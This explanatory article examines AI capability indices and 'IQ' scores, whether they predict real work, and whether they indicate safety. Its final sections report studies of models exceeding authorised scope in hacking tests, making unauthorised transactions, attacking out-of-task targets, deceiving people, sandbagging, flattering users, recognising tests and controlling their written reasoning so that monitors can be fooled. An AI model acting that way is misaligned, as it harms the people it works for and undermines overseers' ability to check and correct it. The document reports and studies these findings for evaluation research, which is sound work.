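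Epoch AI states that scores have meaning only when models are compared. It treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the ECI, as they do on the IQ scale. The objection is right, because the data determine only the order of the models. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, change the formula to match and predict exactly the same benchmark scores.

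Small differences in ECI also need caution. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161, with a 90% interval of about 159 to 164, and the interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166. A two-point lead is well within the margin of error. The uncertainty about which model is better may be somewhat smaller, because part of the error comes from the position of the whole scale and affects both models alike.

### Differences behind the total

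Epoch AI also calculates scores for some individual subjects, using only the benchmarks in that subject but the same scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score, 164, but scores 167 in software engineering, so a programmer who chose between the two by overall score would pick the one that scores lower in programming.

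A mathematics score of 170 means that GPT-6 Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as the formula predicts for a model with a total of 170. In software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 scores three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, even though its total is lower. On a hypothetical programming benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, Claude Fable 5.1 would be expected to score 55% and GPT-6 Astra 48%, a noticeable but not huge difference.

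The pattern is not new. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their totals predicted, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their totals in that subject. These differences are fairly small compared with the 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The total is therefore good for tracking progress over the years but much less helpful for choosing among the best current models, because their totals differ by only a few points, about as much as each model's scores vary between subjects.

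The leaders have changed since September. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now have the highest ECIs, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

A subject score can also hide differences within that subject. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on long office tasks and found GPT-6 Astra about 90 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of any model for how well it presented its work. The total score can also hide excellence in a single speciality if few of the 41 benchmarks cover it.

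### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, starting with a list of human abilities and checking which of them a model has. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of people's test results.

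The AGI score covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. A system that passes every task scores 100%, and Hendrycks and colleagues would then call it AGI.

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
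| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains: reasoning, storing memories, vision and hearing. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero only in storing memories, which includes tasks such as recalling a story after a delay and following a user's corrections over time without a reminder. It had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. This profile is extremely uneven by human standards, since an adult who could do advanced mathematics but form no lasting memories would be a rare medical case.

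Such a profile shows shared gaps that the factor studies leave out. If no model can store new memories, every model gets the same score for that ability, so the correlations between scores don't reflect the gap. A factor analysis could therefore find one strong general ability even if all the models had the same serious gap.

### Ten equal parts

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to emphasise breadth. This is a reasonable aim, but the result depends on how they divided up the abilities. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. Merging those three into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4's only from 27% to 29%.

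A total also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks everywhere except for storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to human level, but it couldn't learn a new job over several weeks as any new employee does. The definition avoids this problem by requiring 100%, but a reader who sees only the total could easily misjudge how much is missing. Multiplying the domain scores would have the opposite fault, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero despite the progress between them.

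Many well-educated adults would score below 100%, because the tasks include calculus, European history, recognising speech and keeping a musical beat. Like Liu and Shi's scores, the 57% is a mark out of 100, not an IQ.

Human abilities also may not be the right categories for machines. The four abilities that Ilić and Gignac took from the same theory did not show up as separate factors in their 591 models. This is a problem for explaining how models differ from one another, but less of a problem for checking whether a model could do what an adult can. A list of human abilities is a sensible place to start that check, even if a model's strengths divide up differently.

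The 57% is now more than a year old and a poor guide to current models. Hendrycks and colleagues published descriptions of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a newer model by hand. Vision has probably improved a great deal, because recent models are much better at picture puzzles. Long-term memory would be harder to judge because some models now keep notes in files and reread them later. An examiner who counts these notes as memory could give a model up to ten points more than one who doesn't.

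## Does a higher score predict better work?

Employers give people ability tests because the scores predict job performance, though researchers dispute how well. A buyer who chooses the model with the higher AI IQ similarly assumes that it will do better work. To test this assumption, someone would have to record the scores first, measure the models on new tasks later, and compare models released at about the same time. The last condition matters because newer models are better at nearly everything.

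No published study seems to have tested whether higher Mensa scores or higher IQs on aiiq.org predict better work. The closest evidence is about general scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, that combine many benchmarks.

### The length of task a model can finish

Most of these studies try to predict a model's time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them while it times them. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert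 two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

General scores track these horizons closely. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared the horizons of 19 models with a general score calculated mostly from developers' published results. Among the 14 newest models, the score accounted for 97.7% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Donahue also cites a stricter test from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicted the horizons of models left out of the calculation. In that test, the general score accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. This suggests that a composite score predicts horizons better than a score from one kind of puzzle.

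But in Donahue's table, release date alone accounts for about 94% of the variation in horizon among the same 14 models, so it predicts horizon nearly as well as the score does. Correcting for date with the formula from the previous section leaves a correlation of about 0.8 between score and horizon, which is still strong but comes from only 14 models by three companies. Several of the benchmarks behind the score also test programming, as METR's tasks do, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

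Forecasts are a harder test. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI used its index in December 2025 to estimate the horizons of three models released within a month of one another.

| Model | Forecast (hours) | METR's result (hours) | METR's margin of error (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.3 to 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.7 |

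The model with the longest forecast had the shortest measured horizon. This is only weak evidence against the index, because the margins of error are wide enough to include two of the three forecasts and the third falls just outside. Still, it suggests that the index helps little in ranking models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on the same day in February 2026, were about three points apart on Donahue's general score, but METR measured horizons of 12.0 hours for Opus and 5.8 for Codex. Donahue suspects that Anthropic trained Opus specifically for long independent work.

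Scores that closely fit past models' results can still give very different forecasts for a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted 40.3 hours, using a different general score that fitted earlier horizons even better (over 99% of the variation). METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Both forecasts are consistent with that estimate, but METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because few of them are that long.

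Even an accurate forecast of the horizon would not predict performance in a job. METR compares its tasks to work for a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

### Tests modelled on paid work

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and covers the 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks (one model can appear at several reasoning settings). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as answering a bank's customers or producing documents for a range of occupations.

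Zhu hid one of these four at a time and predicted it from the average of the other eleven benchmarks. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Release date and model scale accounted for 46%, so the average must explain more than half of the remaining variation. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the figure to 81%, but only with the simpler prediction methods, which also fitted best. The average did better than the factors with methods based on decision trees.

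A general score therefore predicts results on work-like tests rather well. The 77% is probably too high, though, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three work tests. Zhu also had no measure of real work from outside the leaderboard. This matters because Desai (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, tests that shared a format sometimes correlated more strongly than tests of the same concept. For example, two tests can agree because the model works at a command line in both, and that agreement would not extend to a job done by telephone.

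Narrower tests have been poorer predictors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four well-known tests of common sense and eight tasks that need social, temporal or physical reasoning. The common-sense scores consistently predicted results on only a few of the eight tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with people's votes on Arena. Models that did better on the puzzles did not always do better in the votes, though votes are only a rough guide to the quality of a model's work.

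### Full marks on Mensa and 12% on GDPx

In early November 2026, five weeks after NetEase reported two perfect scores on the Mensa test, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields where SemiAnalysis expects AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

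SemiAnalysis set out to make the tasks very hard for current models, so low scores at launch mostly show that it succeeded. They don't show that the Mensa score is worthless. Scores also rose after launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

The Mensa test's ceiling is a bigger problem for prediction. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both got perfect scores, so their scores can't be used to predict which would do better on GDPx.

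No single number would predict the results by field either. At launch, Opus 5.5 came first in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research; and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and, narrowly, software engineering. In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero, partly because the marking there gave no credit for incomplete work.

Some scores were low because of safety filters rather than a lack of ability. Developers add these filters to block certain requests, and they lowered the results of models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues named Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity, although it was well below the leaders overall. A security firm that chose a model by IQ could therefore get one that scores higher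 overall but refuses the work.

### Equal scores, different workers

GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The index is a weighted average of tests in office work, programming, science and general knowledge.

Astra has a higher IQ than Sol on the public Mensa test, 151 to 145, but Sol did better on a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Sol led by about 80 Elo points, which means its work would win about 61% of direct comparisons. Astra was better at long office projects and scored two points higher in programming. It used a third as many tokens as Sol in programming, so it cost about the same despite a price per token 2.5 times as high. Across the general index, it used only about a tenth fewer tokens and cost 75% more per task.

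IQ was no better a guide to programming. In the private test results that ETtoday reported in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored six points higher than Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 scored about two points higher than Sol on the Artificial Analysis coding index. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and both gaps are small, but buyers have to choose between models with gaps this small.

When Artificial Analysis revised the general index in October, Opus 5.5 had the highest total but led on only three of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points lower overall but had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The total also depends on how long a model may reason. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much, so a company that uses the lowest setting to save money can't rely on the score of 58.

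### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

At work, it matters whether a model declines to answer a question it would otherwise get wrong. Artificial Analysis tests this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

The rate differs widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026) and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Suppose each model is asked 100 questions and answers 60 correctly. At those rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and Argon about two. A lawyer or a pharmacist might well prefer Argon even if it answered somewhat fewer questions correctly.

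The rate can also differ greatly between models with the same general score. It was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 61.

A multiple-choice IQ test can't detect whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and it rewards guessing, because a lucky guess earns points and "I don't know" never does. The Intelligence Index counts guessing, but with a weight of only 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Cutting a model's guessing rate from 59% to 4% would therefore raise its total by less than three points.

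### Rating the task as well as the model

All these scores describe the model, not the task. If a model gets 80% on a mathematics test, the best forecast from that average is that it has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, easy or hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues propose rating both the model and the task.

Researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, understanding other minds and the volume of material. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above". A story puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A model's ability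 on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

For example, a model's abilities and a task's demands might be rated on the same four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. The model's average ability (2.25) is higher than the task's average demand (1.25), so comparing the averages would wrongly predict success.

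To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program used a question's 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the chance that the model would get the question right. They judged the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Perfect forecasts score 1 and random guesses score 0.5.

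| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| from tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The ratings predict success on unfamiliar tasks better than a language model trained to do so from the text of the question. The language model scored 0.79 and took 300 hours of computing per model, compared with four seconds for the ratings.

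However, the average score is a weak baseline. It gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly, so it gets 0.5 by definition, and any method that can tell hard questions from easy ones will beat it. A fairer baseline would combine one ability score with one difficulty rating per question. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their ratings predicted nearly as well as all 19, so much of the detail may be unnecessary, but they leave open how well a single rating would predict.

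The method also needs testing on current models. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right, and there were too few hard questions to find its limits. Forecasts for reasoning models like o1 lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. The scales have no upper end, so researchers could add harder questions. They would also need to rate tasks from real jobs, since all 16,108 questions came from existing benchmarks.

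## Does the score say anything about safety?

An intelligence score may not show how dangerous an AI system is. Liu and colleagues proposed their scale partly to measure how much of a threat AI poses, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already explained the problem with such a score in *Superintelligence* (2014). Even if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we wouldn't know what it could do, because it might consist of special-purpose programs that answer test questions superhumanly well and do little else.

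Leading models now clearly have broad abilities, so that worry has faded. But an IQ of 151 doesn't show whether a model can break into a power station's computers, or whether it would try. The first is a question of capability and the second is one of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has a choice, which a test of ability doesn't measure.

The danger a model poses usually depends on both its capability and its behavior. When a criminal asks for help with an attack, the risk depends on how much the model knows and how reliably it refuses. When a model acts on its own, its capability limits the harm it can do. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three abilities that a model needs before it can deceive people strategically. It has to understand its situation, including whether it is in a test or in real use, choose actions for their consequences, and work out what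 others believe. Models have already deceived people strategically in documented cases, so the open question is under what conditions they will do it.

### A rough warning about dangerous skills

Knowledge that could help someone cause great harm tends to rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' general ability with their knowledge of subjects relevant to weapons. Models that ranked higher for general ability also knew more about dangerous biology (a rank correlation of 0.88), hacking (0.86) and dangerous chemistry (0.81). This makes sense because questions on these subjects draw on the same biology, programming and chemistry as ordinary exams.

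A big rise in a general score is a good reason to test a new model for dangerous skills. The score can't replace those tests, as OpenAI's results for two successive models show.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| ExploitGym (turning known software flaws into working attacks) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
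| Sandbox Bench (successes on 22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The general index and the two biology results hardly changed, while the hacking results rose sharply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one level above Sol. Its biology level is "High", the same as Sol's.

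Epoch AI's index rose from 161 to 166 between the two models. But it could have risen by the same five points if Astra had improved at biology instead of hacking, and the company would then have needed quite different safeguards. A low score is also weak reassurance, because a model may deliberately score below its ability.

### A threshold for each danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for severe risks, has separate ratings for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves AI. Astra is below the High level in self-improvement. Before the launch, OpenAI said that either of two abilities would put a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected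 target, given only a broad goal.

The dangers have also arisen at different times. In June 2025 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because its models were approaching the High level for biology, while the Critical level for hacking became a concern only in 2026. OpenAI could not have used a single score to decide which safeguards to build first.

For biology, the High level concerns whether a model could help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory know-how and bases the thresholds on experts' results. Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, where the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It scored 41% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory instructions, where the threshold is 54%. Like an IQ, these results compare a model with people, but the people are specialists in work relevant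 to this danger.

Another of the four tests shows how a total score can understate what a cautious model knows when refusals count as mistakes. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical know-how, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. As a precaution, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a right answer, and that score was 90%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a threshold for each danger. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

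Another threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, for example by influencing how an AI company trains its next models. Anthropic treats capability and propensity as separate kinds of evidence for this threshold. At first, a developer may be able to argue that its models aren't capable of serious sabotage. As that argument becomes less convincing, the developer will probably also need monitoring and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

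Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research depends partly on general ability. One way to cross it is for overall AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. A general score could help to detect this, but only if it had no ceiling and its points were of equal size. The Mensa test has a ceiling, and the points on Epoch AI's index may not be of equal size, so the index could rise twice as fast even if the rate of progress hadn't doubled.

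### Which safety tests follow general ability

A general score could still help in judging propensity if more capable models also behaved better. Ren and colleagues checked whether they do, using a large set of safety benchmarks.

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They calculated the first principal component of these results. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
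3. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and safety, which compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the more capable of any two models is always the safer one, and −1 if it is always the less safe one.

They regarded correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, two of the ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average.

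| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts that try to trick it into giving harmful help | −0.31 |
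| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks closely followed general ability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, watch these scores rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

The more capable models knew more about ethics but more often told users what they wanted to hear. This may be because ETHICS tests knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behaviour. Ren and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively and want researchers to measure the correlation with capability for every new benchmark. The correlation of −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI is less alarming than it sounds, because scores differed little between models. The trend for sycophancy was almost as strong (−0.66)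 in base models, which have not had chat training, so training models to please users is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even a test with a reassuring name can mostly measure ability. The Brier score is a common way to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It has two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

Here c is the model's stated confidence, p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another is right 95% of the time but always gives 100% confidence, and its score is 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. The second model is overconfident but scores much better because it gets more answers right.

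Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. When Ren and colleagues measured only the error in stated confidence, the correlation was 0.20. How well a model's stated confidence matches its results thus seems largely separate from its general ability. This fits the finding that current models with equal general scores differ greatly in how often they guess.

These correlations describe the models of 2024, and developers can change them by training for a particular behaviour, so the sycophancy result doesn't mean that every future model will flatter users more than the last.

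### Deception and erratic failures in newer models

More recent studies also find no simple relationship. *DecepEval* (2026) measured how often AI agents deceived people, with and without an inducement. In tasks that involved using tools, more capable models generally deceived less when induced, but in coding they tended to deceive slightly more. On long tasks, the rate was often close to 100%, which leaves little room for differences between more and less capable models.

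Deception rates also seemed to depend on the developer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates although their capability scores differed. Claude models deceived more under inducement than GPT models with similar coding ability. Shared training choices within a company may explain this, though *DecepEval* does not establish the cause.

Failures can also be consistent or erratic, and a total score doesn't show which. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

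error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that a model repeats every time, and variance is the error that changes between attempts. An agent that always deletes the same wrong file has a bias, while one that deletes a different file each time has high variance. The difference matters for safety because running a model several times and comparing the results can expose erratic mistakes but not consistent ones.

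Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that very capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

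The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Suppose a small model's error is 0.40, half of it variance, and a large model's is 0.10, four-fifths of it variance. The large model is more incoherent by this measure, but its variance is lower (0.08 versus 0.20), and so is its squared bias (0.02 versus 0.20). Much of the evidence also comes from exam questions and coding tasks. A wrong answer about chemistry isn't the pursuit of a goal, so the prediction about future accidents goes well beyond the data.

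Capability can also distort the measurement of propensity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that further training can make a model forget facts or become worse at spotting misleading questions. The model will then give more false answers, which a test may record as dishonesty even if the model is no more inclined to deceive than before. The study therefore measures each retrained model's ability and flags any drop of more than five percentage points. Models with larger drops tended to show larger changes in behaviour, but the content of the training data had a separate effect.

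### An IQ of 145 and an IQ of 151

On the Mensa Norway test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 145 and GPT-6 Astra 151, a difference of two puzzles. When OpenAI tested whether the models stayed within their assigned task, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

OpenAI built this test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on hard hacking problems from ExploitGym. In these problems, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI chose some of the hardest and planted a second flag in a nearby system that was not part of the task. That flag took real effort to steal but was easier to get than the assigned flag. According to OpenAI's system card, Sol's rate of substantial attacks on that system was 55% at maximum reasoning effort, and 60% in a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's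 rate was zero both times.

Smarter models were not consistently safer in the updated test, even though the smarter of these two was. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same generation as GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the planted system in 20% of cases, a third of Sol's rate. GPT-6 Sol is about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it never attacked the planted system. Differences in training are a more likely explanation than differences in ability. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

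Models with the same IQ score can also behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 136 on TrackingAI's private test. In simulated office work that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant cases and Terra in 25%. Adding a few paragraphs of rules on when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate to 7% and Terra's to 5%, a larger change than the difference between the two models. An IQ test would not have shown either effect.

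However, the gap between 48% and zero comes from one developer's test of one pair of models. The test used two planted systems and unusually hard problems, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers. The gap was smaller in more ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

Astra looked much worse in a different test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its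 behaviour on a real network could be better or worse.

This awareness of testing also weakens the good results as evidence of safety. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of the samples at maximum effort, so Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Checking Astra's written reasoning for signs of bad intent is also less reliable, because Astra can control what it writes there. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, it could shape its reasoning as instructed 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol.
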